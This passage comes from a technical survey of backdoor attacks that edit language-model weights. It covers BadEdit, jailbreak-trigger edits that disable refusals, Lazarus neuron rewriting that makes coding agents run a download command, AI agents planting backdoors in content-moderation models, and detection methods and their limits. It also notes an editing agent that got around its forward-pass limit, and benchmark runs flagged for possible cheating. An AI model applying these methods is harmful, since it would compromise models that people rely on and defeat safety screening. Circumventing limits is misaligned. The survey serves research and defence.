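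Qiu and colleagues say their method needs fewer than 30 samples and less than 500 seconds to insert a backdoor. On a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, the edits took from 36.6 seconds with five samples to 242.7 seconds with 30. The slowest would cost about 13 cents at $2 per GPU-hour.

Using more examples took longer and did not make the backdoor more reliable. With five, it worked 100% of the time on film reviews and 94% on factual questions, but with 30 the rate on factual questions fell to 63%. Reliability also depended on the type of name when the model had to pick out names in news reports. The backdoor nearly always worked for places and organisations and almost never for people. On news topics, it worked at least 99.8% of the time with a plain prompt, but between 67% and 99% when the prompt contained worked examples.

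As with BadEdit, most of the backdoors survived later training. After Qiu and colleagues trained adapters on the full clean review and news datasets, the attack success rate stayed between 92% and 98%.

Side effects were less predictable, and an edit that did little harm to one model could do more to another. On the Llama model, clean accuracy changed little on most tasks. In Baichuan2, another 7-billion-parameter chat model, an edit with five examples lowered clean accuracy on film reviews from 89.9% to 70.8%. Training an adapter on clean reviews raised accuracy to 96.6%, the same as an unedited model reached with this training, and the backdoor still worked 96.3% of the time. But a user who tested the model before training it would see a clear loss of accuracy.

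### Models trained to refuse

Most people now use models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker may want a trigger that turns off these refusals. Early editing methods could make a model begin its answer with "Sure", but it would often still refuse a few words later.

Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, tried to solve this by calculating a value that favours several agreeable openings at once. Instead of a dataset of examples, they needed only prompts generated from a list of banned topics. With four openings, the edit took 15.64 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, using one Nvidia RTX 8000. The edited Llama-2-7B complied with 63% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with 10% for the original model without the trigger. Using 16 openings raised the rate to between 69% and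 75%, depending on the set of requests.

Vicuna-7B had the highest overall rate, 87%, but the unedited model already complied with 40% of the same requests. Chen and colleagues also compared their attack with an earlier one that poisoned the human feedback used to train Llama-2-7B. The earlier attack succeeded about 89% of the time, but nearly all the answers it produced were one sentence long. Editing produced longer answers, which would usually be more useful to an attacker.

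Jiang and colleagues calculated a value that makes agreement more likely and words such as "sorry" less likely. Their edit took about a minute on average and used ten prompts to estimate the trigger's key. The table shows their results averaged over three collections of harmful requests, all with the trigger present. The last column shows the change in the average score on seven tests of general ability.

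| Model | Unedited | BadEdit | DualEdit | Change in ability after DualEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11% | 65% | 79% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 60% | 78% | −1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 51% | 72% | −3.0 points |

Both attacks worked less well on the two newer models, and DualEdit damaged those models more. Jiang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.48 points, but that figure includes the small gain for Llama-2. On one set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5's score fell from 90.7% to 83.5%.

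The success of an edit seems to depend more on the type of behaviour than on the age of the model. BadEdit had reached 98% on film reviews in Llama-2-7B, compared with 65% here on harmful requests in the chat version. Changing a label takes only one word, but a model answering a harmful request has to keep complying for many sentences, and its safety training can make it stop at any point.

### How well the figures hold on other models

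Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on three larger models, Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on every task, and clean accuracy dropped by about 3% at most. Together with the later attacks on chat models, these results show that editing can take minutes or less in models several times the size of GPT2-XL. In 2026, however, a different Li and colleagues, who wrote the survey of fine-tuning, tested BadEdit on more recent models and got much worse results.

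| Model | Film reviews: clean accuracy | Film reviews: attack success rate | News: clean accuracy | News: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.7% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9% | 1.7% | 32.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 10.9% | 51.5% | 0% |

The survey team suggest that newer models have more layers, which gradually dilute the effect of the edit. That can't be the main reason, because these three models have 16, 28 and 36 layers, while GPT2-XL has 48. Parameter count doesn't explain it either, since the smallest of the three has fewer parameters than GPT2-XL.

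The two Llama models are also poor test subjects because neither did much better than guessing, which would give about 50% accuracy on the reviews and 25% on the news. When a model is close to guessing, it is difficult to judge whether a trigger changes its answer. Qwen3-4B handled the reviews well, so its 10.9% is better evidence that BadEdit doesn't transfer automatically. The survey team chose new layers for each model but otherwise kept the main settings from the original paper, and an attacker who tuned them might do better. The figure of 120 seconds doesn't include the time that tuning would take or the understanding of the method it would require.

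An edited backdoor may be harder to find once it works. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that different backdoors share. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, and trained a detector on one fine-tuned backdoor to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They planted a film-review backdoor in Qwen3-8B twice, once by training an adapter and once with BadEdit.

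The detector's score is how often it ranks a triggered prompt above a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored 0.764 on the adapter backdoor and 0.523 on the edited one. Suppressing the most useful shared feature lowered the attack success rate by 96% for the adapter and 42% for the edit. These results cover only one edited backdoor in one model, but they suggest that a detector developed on fine-tuned backdoors could miss edited ones.

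None of these teams edited a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Calculating an edit requires holding the whole model in memory, so larger models need more memory even if the number of examples stays the same. Many of the largest open models divide each feed-forward layer into separate "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. The trigger might reach different experts in different sentences, so an attacker might have to edit several.

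These methods also control long outputs only loosely. DualEdit plants only short, fixed openings, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation, and the model writes the rest of the answer. Qiu and colleagues found that their edited model sometimes reproduced the planted phrase, sometimes copied only its structure, and sometimes dropped it and wrote other dangerous text. That may be enough to spread misleading claims, but not to plant a command, which has to be exact.

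## Lazarus and the rewriting of a few inactive neurons

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, an attack that can reliably make a model write an exact command. BadEdit and its successors can change how a model answers, but they can't reliably do this. Lazarus rewrites fewer than ten neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer, and each one forces a single token of the command.

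The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration with Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model built for command-line work. The model had to fix a web server and behaved normally for three turns. When the server returned a connection error, the model wrote a command that downloaded and ran a script, which only printed a banner. A command of a few tokens can fetch a program of any length, so a small edit to the weights can do a lot of damage. The attacker must be able to change the weights. Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

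### Dormant neurons

In the last step of a feed-forward layer, v = Wk, each number in k is the output of one neuron. Each neuron has its own column in W, so the value v is a sum over neurons:

v = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

Here a is a neuron's output for the current token, and w is the neuron's column, a fixed list of numbers that makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

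Nemotron's last layer has more than 12,000 neurons, and many of them make almost no difference to what the model writes. Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching it off leaves the next-token probabilities nearly unchanged on ordinary text. They measure the change by KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the tokens the original model would write, where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. Identical models score zero. Switching off 128 neurons in Nemotron or Qwen3.6-27B kept the score below 0.001. At that level, the probability of any next token shifts by at most 2.2 percentage points on average.

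Rewriting a dormant neuron removes its old output, which hardly affected ordinary text, and adds a new one, which has to stay close to zero until the trigger appears. In the models that Zeng and colleagues studied, a neuron's output is roughly z₁z₂ / (1 + e^(−z₁)), where z₁ and z₂ are two weighted sums of its inputs. The basic version of Lazarus makes the two sums equal, so the output becomes z² / (1 + e^(−z)). The neuron outputs 35.9 if the trigger gives z = 6, and 0.09, about 400 times less, if ordinary text gives z = −6. Doubling the weights raises the ratio to more than 160,000.

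This requires a weighted sum that is positive for the trigger and negative for everything else. Such sums probably exist, because the researchers found that simple classifiers given the last layer's input could distinguish triggered text from other text with over 96% accuracy in all three models they studied. But their mathematical guarantee requires a stricter separation and covers only the clean text that the attacker has checked.

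### One neuron for each token

A neuron can only scale its column, so a rewritten neuron always favours the same token. Lazarus therefore uses a chain of neurons. The first responds to the trigger and forces the first token, the second responds to the trigger followed by that token, and so on.

Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, P neurons are enough to output P tokens. They need a further assumption to rule out fewer, because several tokens might share neurons. Most of their tests used a short, harmless command that prints a marker. This command took seven neurons in Nemotron and six in Qwen, presumably because the two models split the text into tokens differently. The download command in the demonstration took ten.

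Each neuron has three lists of weights. If each list holds about 4,000 numbers, as is common in models of Nemotron's size, seven neurons contain about 84,000 weights. That is 0.001% of the model, compared with 2–3% for BadEdit.

The edit has to be larger to work with several agent programs, because each expects commands in its own format. The researchers rewrote 60 neurons in Qwen and trained them on 15 formats at once, using a command that deletes a decoy folder. On new tasks, the model produced the whole action correctly 74.8% of the time in one format from the training data, 26.2% in another, and 40.0% in a format it had not been trained on. In 88 of the 96 failures in the second format, the command was correct and the mistake was in the surrounding syntax, usually the punctuation. The command alone was therefore correct 94% of the time, but the agent program would still have rejected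 many of the actions with syntax errors.

### How many examples it takes

The attacker needs examples of the target model at work. Zeng and colleagues recorded sessions, which they call trajectories, of each model working on public coding tasks and answering ordinary questions. They then inserted the command after the trigger in some of these trajectories. The table shows results for a trigger that appears during the task, such as a word in a tool's output.

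| Model | Neurons | Trajectories | Attack success rate | KL divergence on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

For Nemotron, seven trajectories with the trigger and 16 without it were enough. A hundred times more data barely raised the success rate but cut the disturbance to clean text to an eighth. For Qwen, the edit hardly disturbed clean text even with 23 trajectories, but the backdoor failed about half the time, and more data raised its success rate by 33 percentage points. An attacker can't assume that an amount of data that worked on one model will work on another.

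Part of the gap may come from how the models were tested. Nemotron's training and testing used the same agent program, while Qwen's testing added a third program to the two used in training. With the full data, Qwen's edit reached 98.2% on validation sessions from the same pool as the training data, but 83.7% in the final test.

The figure of 23 also excludes the data used in other steps. The researchers used 1,608 clean trajectories to choose Nemotron's seven neurons and about 1,200 more to compare training settings. Such trajectories are easy to record from public tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that 23 would be enough for the whole attack.

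The third model was Gemma-4-31B, from Google. Across Qwen and Gemma, The Hacker News reports success rates from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up. These rates come from recorded sessions, where the researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether the model predicted the next one. They let only Nemotron write freely, for up to two responses per session, and it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions. In tests of one of the two kinds of trigger, it also produced the command in 3 of 2,169 sessions that had no trigger. At that rate, an agent would run the command once or twice in every 1,000 ordinary tasks, which could expose the backdoor.

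Standard tests would probably not reveal the backdoor. Two edited versions of Qwen each completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, and scored 0 to 4.2 percentage points lower than the original on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

### The formula and the training steps

The paper's abstract describes the edit as "without model training". This is true of the basic version, which calculates the new weights from forward passes. That version usually forced the command reliably, but it could badly damage the model. In Nemotron, with a trigger that appeared during the task, the KL divergence on clean text was 2.82, which means that the tokens the original model would have written had, on a geometric average, a seventeenth of their original probability. The researchers then ran 500 gradient steps on the same seven neurons, which reduced the divergence to 0.0022,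 or a probability loss of about 0.2%. All the success rates in the table are for edits with these extra steps.

The formula mattered less than the choice of neurons. The researchers tried skipping the formula and running the gradient steps from the neurons' original weights, which amounts to fine-tuning only a handful of neurons. Success on new tasks then ranged from 78% to 98% across Qwen and Nemotron, compared with 82% to 100% with the formula.

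Zeng and colleagues don't report running time or hardware, but both can be roughly estimated. Running Nemotron takes about 16 gigabytes of memory, and running Qwen about 54. Everything before the last layer stays fixed, so each trajectory needs to pass through those layers only once, and the gradient steps can reuse the results. If a trajectory averages 5,000 tokens, one pass over Nemotron's 2,405 trajectories takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed and price assumed for BadEdit, an A100 would finish in about half an hour, for about $1. The same pass for Qwen would cost about $3.50.

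Recording the trajectories probably takes more compute than this, because the model has to generate them by working with real tools in isolated environments. The researchers tried 18 combinations of settings for each model and trigger. All 108 runs reached at least 90% success on the validation data, so an attacker who accepted somewhat larger side effects could skip most of that search.

Lazarus avoids some of the preparation that made *Kerkoporta*'s coding agents resource-intensive to fine-tune. The target model makes its own recordings, so the attacker doesn't need a much larger model to make them, and there is no separate stage to repair the target's coding ability. The examples go directly from the trigger to the command, whereas Syros and colleagues had to include written reasoning that mentioned the trigger. The attacker still needs the test environments and must know how the victim's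 agent program formats its commands.

### Further training and other models

Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning, and results for other backdoors differ widely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning removed an ordinary data-poisoning backdoor from one small model and left its success rate below 5% in another. BadEdit's backdoors still worked 48–54% of the time, far less often than in most of Li and colleagues' own tests.

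Lazarus might last longer because its neurons are almost inactive on clean text, so clean training should produce very little gradient in their weights. Hong and colleagues relied on the same effect in image classifiers. But fine-tuning can also change the earlier layers, and a neuron set to respond to one pattern of inputs may stop responding if that pattern shifts. A defender could also delete dormant neurons before fine-tuning, and the rewritten ones would be likely targets. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether this removes the backdoor.

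None of the three models uses a mixture-of-experts design, and none has more than 31 billion parameters, so the attack remains untested on the largest open models. The researchers also suggest that Qwen and Gemma need more data or more gradient steps for longer sessions, where the trigger can appear at any point in eight turns instead of two.

### Finding the edited neurons

A rewritten neuron usually needs abnormally large weights to override the token the model would otherwise choose, and these weights can reveal the edit. Zeng and colleagues tested several ways of finding them without the original model for comparison, using 114 edited copies of the three models and 103 unaltered public models.

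In one test, a language model examined each checkpoint for up to two hours and judged whether someone had tampered with it. In another, a simple statistical classifier used up to five measurements of the last layer's weights. The researchers trained the classifier on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
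| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Classifier, two measurements suggested by a language model | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Classifier, three measurements based on how Lazarus works | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Classifier, all five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models, so its low false positive rate is less useful than it looks. Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones.

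Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as detectable by frontier agents, and its abstract credits agents with building the best detector. But the agents had a good deal of help. Two of the detector's five measurements came from consulting a language model that had information about the attack's code, and the other three came from the mathematics of the attack. A defender facing an unfamiliar kind of edit would not have this information about the code or the mathematics.

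The test was also small. The full classifier caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, so the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 2% to 26%. All the edited models were variants of the same three models, and the classifier had trained on other variants of them. It may therefore do worse on new models or against an attacker who tries to evade it.

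Even if the rates are accurate, most alarms will be false when few models carry a backdoor. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models and 10 of them have a Lazarus edit:

edited models flagged: 10 × 0.914 ≈ 9

clean models flagged: 990 × 0.097 ≈ 96

Only about one alarm in 12 is real. If only one of the 1,000 models has an edit, the company gets about 97 false alarms and probably one real one. A pass is more informative. In the first example, about 895 models pass and probably only one of them has an edit, so the risk for a model that passes falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

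The company could then have Opus 5.5 audit the 105 flagged models, which would take up to 210 hours of running time. If the classifier and the audit make their mistakes independently, about seven models would remain flagged, five of them edited, but the audit would miss four other edited models that the classifier had caught. Zeng and colleagues did not test this combination, and the two methods may well miss the same edits.

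If the original weights are available, comparing a checkpoint with them is a much more reliable way to detect the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few lists of weights by a lot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the Lazarus paper, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison.

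### An idea from a coding agent

Zeng and colleagues credit their central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5. They write that in February 2026 it discovered autonomously that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained to produce several tokens. Elsewhere they call this "a targeted use" of the agent, so someone had apparently given it a related problem. They don't describe its instructions or say how many attempts it needed.

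The researchers spent the following months working out the theory, testing more models and developing defences. An attacker with one target and one command could skip most of that work and start from the published method. They would still have to set up the test environments and check that the backdoor worked, but a coding agent can help with this too. Opus 4.5 was an old model when the paper appeared, and Wang and colleagues have had a newer one, GPT-6 Astra, carry out entire edits on smaller networks.

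## AI agents that edit weights on request

A coding agent supplied the central idea for Lazarus, and people developed it into an attack. In weight-space programming, by contrast, the user gives a general-purpose language model another network's weights and a request in plain language, and the model chooses which weights to change and edits them itself. The term comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which four researchers at MIT published on 2 November. Before the end of that month, at least three other groups had used the technique to plant backdoors.

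In the MIT team's best-known experiment, GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. 93% of the model's answers to a set of mathematics problems ended that way. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and the share of problems the model solved rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the repair took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to recover from an outage. Astra could also request up to 50 evaluations, each with as many as several hundred examples.

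Critics accepted the result but questioned how new it was. Honnibal (*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, 2026) objected that Astra read raw numbers only in the experiments on tiny networks, and repaired Qwen by writing programs and running the model. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, 2026) showed that the repair was a special case of activation steering, a known way of pushing a model's internal activity in a fixed direction. Barry (*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, 2026) replaced about eight hours of Astra's search with a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. Goedecke (*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, 2026) argued that a smart human researcher could have done everything in the study.

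An attacker doesn't need superhuman ability, though. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors required a specialist's judgement at every layer, and BadEdit worked poorly on newer models without retuning. If a language model can make those choices, an attacker can buy the expertise by the token. Barry's result suggests that this may be inefficient, but an attacker who can't do the work alone may accept that.

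### Editing without seeing the model run

Wang and colleagues, at Shandong University, tested whether language models could plant a backdoor in a neural network using only its weights. The editing model received a trained network and a description of the behaviour to add. It had no task examples, could not run the network or calculate gradients, and received no feedback on how well its edit worked. It could consult public reference material when editing image classifiers, and the target's vocabulary when editing a language model.

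Five language models each edited the same three targets: a digit classifier with about 235,000 weights, a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights that classifies small photographs, and a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned to classify news articles. The edits had to make the digit classifier answer "0" and the ResNet-18 answer "airplane" when an image had a white square in its lower-right corner, and make Qwen answer "Sports" when an article contained the word "flag". Each cell in the last two columns gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

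| Editor | Digits: weights changed | ResNet-18 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1.3% / 92.0% | 0.9% / 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% / 90.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% / 83.5% | 0.9% / 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% / 85.8% | 0.9% / 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% / 69.5% | 3.5% / 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.3% / 91.6% | 1.0% / 94.8% |

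All five succeeded on the digit classifier, with a 100% attack success rate and no measurable loss of clean accuracy. This was probably easy because handwritten digits sit in the middle of a black frame. The corner pixels are almost always zero, so an editor can change the weights that multiply them without affecting the model's output on ordinary images.

Photographs rarely have an empty corner, and a ResNet's filters slide across the whole image, so an edit that responds to the white square may also respond to other bright patches. Four editors succeeded, but three of them noticeably damaged the network. DeepSeek changed the fewest weights of the four, yet its network labelled 24% of ordinary photographs from other classes as airplanes. Astra changed almost three times as many weights, and its network mislabelled 1.8% of such photographs as airplanes.

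Only Astra backdoored the language model, a version of Qwen, by changing 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. It also backdoored two other versions of Qwen, changing up to 0.11% of their weights. Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights without producing a backdoor. Astra's edits compared well with fine-tuning on poisoned data. Fine-tuning also reached a 100% attack success rate on Qwen, with clean accuracy of 94.0%, and its attack success rate on the ResNet was 94.6%.

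Wang and colleagues had no complete record of attempts, and they say their results describe the edited models they obtained, not the chance that a new request will work. That chance could be much lower than the results suggest. If an editor succeeds on one request in five, ten requests produce at least one working backdoor 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the best of the ten would look the same in the table as a success on the first try. In a comparison on harmless tasks in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), one of the four editors did worse than fine-tuning once the researchers counted its unfinished runs.

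An attacker can test each edited model and discard the failures, so a low success rate raises the cost of the attack but doesn't prevent it. If one edit in five succeeds, a working backdoor costs on average five times as much as a single request. The backdoor might be less flexible than a score of 100% implies, because the trigger always came at the end of the article, just before the model chose its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on an exploratory edit suggest that the edit relied on this position, and the researchers did not test the trigger elsewhere in an article.

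### Letting the editor test its work

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, from Tsinghua University, reports the repeated runs that Wang and colleagues lacked. The editor was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that had failed on Qwen2.5-0.5B. This time it had about 770 labelled reviews and could run the target model on a graphics card as it worked. The editor planted a working backdoor in all 18 sessions, which covered three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters and two sets of reviews. The trigger made the models label positive reviews as negative 99.2% of the time on average, and 97.6% on the set of reviews the editor hadn't seen.

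A session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in model usage. The two studies used different targets and tasks, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement, but the session records suggest it mattered a great deal. The first edits made the trigger work most of the time but also made the models respond to similar symbols, which raised the worst error rates by 25 to 55 percentage points. The editor revised its work about four times per session and reduced that increase to less than four points. It had to redo 171 of its 436 calculations because they failed outright.

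In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor chose the model's last layer without being told which layer to edit. One of these edits changed a single neuron, or 6,144 weights. In the other session, the editor chose a middle layer, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped by more than six points.

The trigger would be awkward to use in practice. It was a section sign (§) placed after the last word of the prompt, and the researchers required the model to ignore the same sign inside a review, so someone who could only write reviews could not set it off.

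### Backdoors in models that read images

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried a harder task. They targeted vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. Three of these models screen images for unsafe content, so a backdoor could let a forbidden picture through. The editing agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2, had to design the trigger as well as the edit. They could change each colour value in the picture by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice.

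The agents could run the target model but could not train it or calculate gradients. They could freely use 50 calibration images. A separate server tested their edits on another 50 images and returned only overall scores. The researchers paired the images with eight written safety policies, none of which appeared in the final tests. Everything ran on a machine with one A100 GPU. The table shows the five completed runs on content-moderation models.

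| Target | Agent | Weights changed | Forward passes | Time | Model usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (0.9 billion parameters) | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 3,611 | 132 min | $22.52 |
| QwenGuard (3.8 billion) | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 3,116 | 122 min | $15.07 |
| QwenGuard | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 3,354 | 142 min | $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4.3 billion) | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 2,202 | 58 min | $9.80 |
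| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 3,617 | 125 min | $29.12 |

Mythos made the smallest edit, on ShieldGemma 2, in the most expensive run. It changed about 1/46 as many weights as Opus did, but the run cost three times as much and took twice as long. Opus altered the last layer so that the trigger raised the score for "safe", while Mythos altered the part that handles images so that the rest of the model treated a triggered picture as if it were blank grey.

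On three public test sets, the trigger made QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2 pass at least 98% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The rate for LlavaGuard was 93% to 98%. Scores on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Dabholkar and colleagues also backdoored two models that read text in images, for $10 and $21. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer "1337" to any question about an image containing the trigger. PaliGemma did so every time. Qwen2-VL did so for all everyday scenes and 96% of scanned documents, but only 78% of shop receipts. Most of its failures were on long, narrow receipts. When it failed, it gave a garbled "1337", never the correct answer to the question. LlavaGuard's failures were also mainly on tall, narrow images, so a high score on 50 validation images can hide a weakness on images of another shape.

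The researchers then tested whether the backdoors survive quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision. Results varied widely across the six edited models they compressed. The version of ShieldGemma 2 that Opus edited kept both its backdoor and its normal behaviour at 8 and 4 bits per weight. PaliGemma's backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits, but only 74% of its ordinary answers matched those of an unedited model compressed the same way. Several others lost the backdoor and broke down on ordinary images too. For example, both edited versions of QwenGuard produced almost nothing but malformed answers at 8 bits.

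In Dabholkar and colleagues' tests, compressing Opus's version of QwenGuard to 4 bits removed the backdoor completely, and the model still agreed with an unedited one on 98% of ordinary inputs. This contradicts their conclusion that this kind of compression, called quantization, either leaves the backdoor in place or ruins the model. A user who compresses a downloaded model may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. If compression ruins the model instead, that is a useful warning of tampering, because the unedited models worked normally at both precisions. The test used only 50 samples per model. An attacker who expected users to compress the model could also check for these problems before releasing it.

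### What "no training" leaves out

The three studies all avoid training the target, but they gave their editors very different resources.

| | Wang and colleagues | *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* | Dabholkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest target | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Examples | None | About 770 reviews, plus 256 in a hidden test | 50 images, plus 50 in a hidden test |
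| Running the target | Not allowed | Allowed, within a budget | 2,202 to 3,617 forward passes for content moderation |
| Graphics card | Not reported | RTX 4090 | A100 |
| Time per run | Not reported | 16.5 minutes | 58 to 142 minutes for content moderation |
| Model usage per run | Not reported | $1.74 | About $10 to $29 |

Most attackers would not need to follow Wang and colleagues' restrictions, because a hundred pictures are easy to find and anyone who can edit a model's weights can usually run it too. Their protocol is a good test of what an editor can work out from weights alone, but the other two protocols are closer to what an attacker would do and give a better idea of the compute, data and access a backdoor needs.

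Running the target model is part of that cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting an A100 for the content-moderation runs would add about $2 to $5 each. Dabholkar and colleagues say their few thousand forward passes take much less compute than training a backdoor, but they didn't train one for comparison. Training on an example takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, so 3,617 passes take about as much compute as training once on 1,200 examples, and some of the fine-tuning attacks in earlier work needed no more than that.

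The editor does most of the computing. Every token it reads or writes requires a forward pass through its own network, which is probably far larger than the target. The sizes of these editor models aren't public, but one that used 100 billion weights per token would perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a million tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, all 3,617 passes through ShieldGemma 2 would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a sixth as many. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the editor makes no forward passes through the target, but it still has to run its own network. Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't show that editing takes less total computation than fine-tuning.

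Analysing the weights also takes computation. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) point out in *WeightBench* that a standard way of breaking a weight matrix into simpler parts often takes more arithmetic than running the whole network once. In early trials for *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, the editor sometimes got around its limit on forward passes by saving the target's internal activity from a few permitted runs and multiplying it by the weights on an ordinary processor to preview an edit. The researchers had to redesign the tools to stop this.

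Weight-space programming can cost more than the training it replaces. The timed fine-tuning run in BadEdit would cost less than $5 at the same rental price, while the cheapest of Dabholkar and colleagues' edits cost $9.80, excluding the graphics card. The extra money pays for planning, choosing layers and repeated testing, which would otherwise take a specialist's time. These prices would rarely deter someone who lacked the skill to do that work.

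### Using an agent to find the edits

Dabholkar and colleagues also used an agent to look for the backdoors. It could read a model's weights but could not run the model, see any example inputs or compare the weights with the original. It correctly labelled every model as edited or unedited.

The agent looked for three signs. A few layers had unusually large weights while their neighbours looked normal. Some weights carried a signal through parts of the network that were otherwise almost inactive. Others, near the output, made particular words such as "Safe" much more likely. In the clean models, it found ordinary explanations for large weights.

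The researchers had seven edited models. Even with seven correct answers out of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate goes down to 59%. They don't say how many clean models they tested. If they used only the five originals, a false positive rate as high as 52% would still be consistent with no false alarms. A company that screens thousands of downloads would want a false positive rate well under 1%, and showing that it is even below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

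The edits may also have been easy to find. Each one had to carry a signal from the picture through the image-processing part and the language model to the answer. Nobody had asked the editing agents to hide their changes from an auditor, either. When Zeng and colleagues had Opus 5.5 look for Lazarus edits, which affect only one layer, it flagged 56% of them.

The audit also looked for edits in general rather than backdoors specifically. Takehi and colleagues' repair of Qwen is also a small, concentrated change to the weights, so an auditor that relies on such signs might flag it. If developers start to fix their models this way, harmless edits will become a common cause of alarms. The test included no models with harmless edits, so it doesn't show whether the agent can distinguish them from backdoors.

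### How well agents understand weights

WeightBench measures these abilities on 42 harmless tasks. The agents have to read what a network does, repair faults, recognise requests that can't be met, write small networks from scratch and compress models without data. The score rewards improvement on the task and deducts for damage elsewhere:

score = gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

Here D is the drop in the model's other abilities, u is the size of the edit as a share of the limit, and c is the share of the computing budget used. An edit that achieves 80% of the possible improvement but lowers other abilities by 10% scores 0.64 before the deductions for edit size and computing use. The table shows average scores for three of the five agents.

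| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) | 0.19 |
| Recognising impossible requests | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Compressing without data | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The better agents read and write small networks well, but none came close to repairing a language model as well as training could. Opus's score on impossible requests is about what guessing would give. These figures are lower bounds because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run their automatic checks flagged for possible cheating and had not yet reviewed those runs. The checks flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38. Marasini and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, the only editor to backdoor all three of Wang and colleagues' targets.

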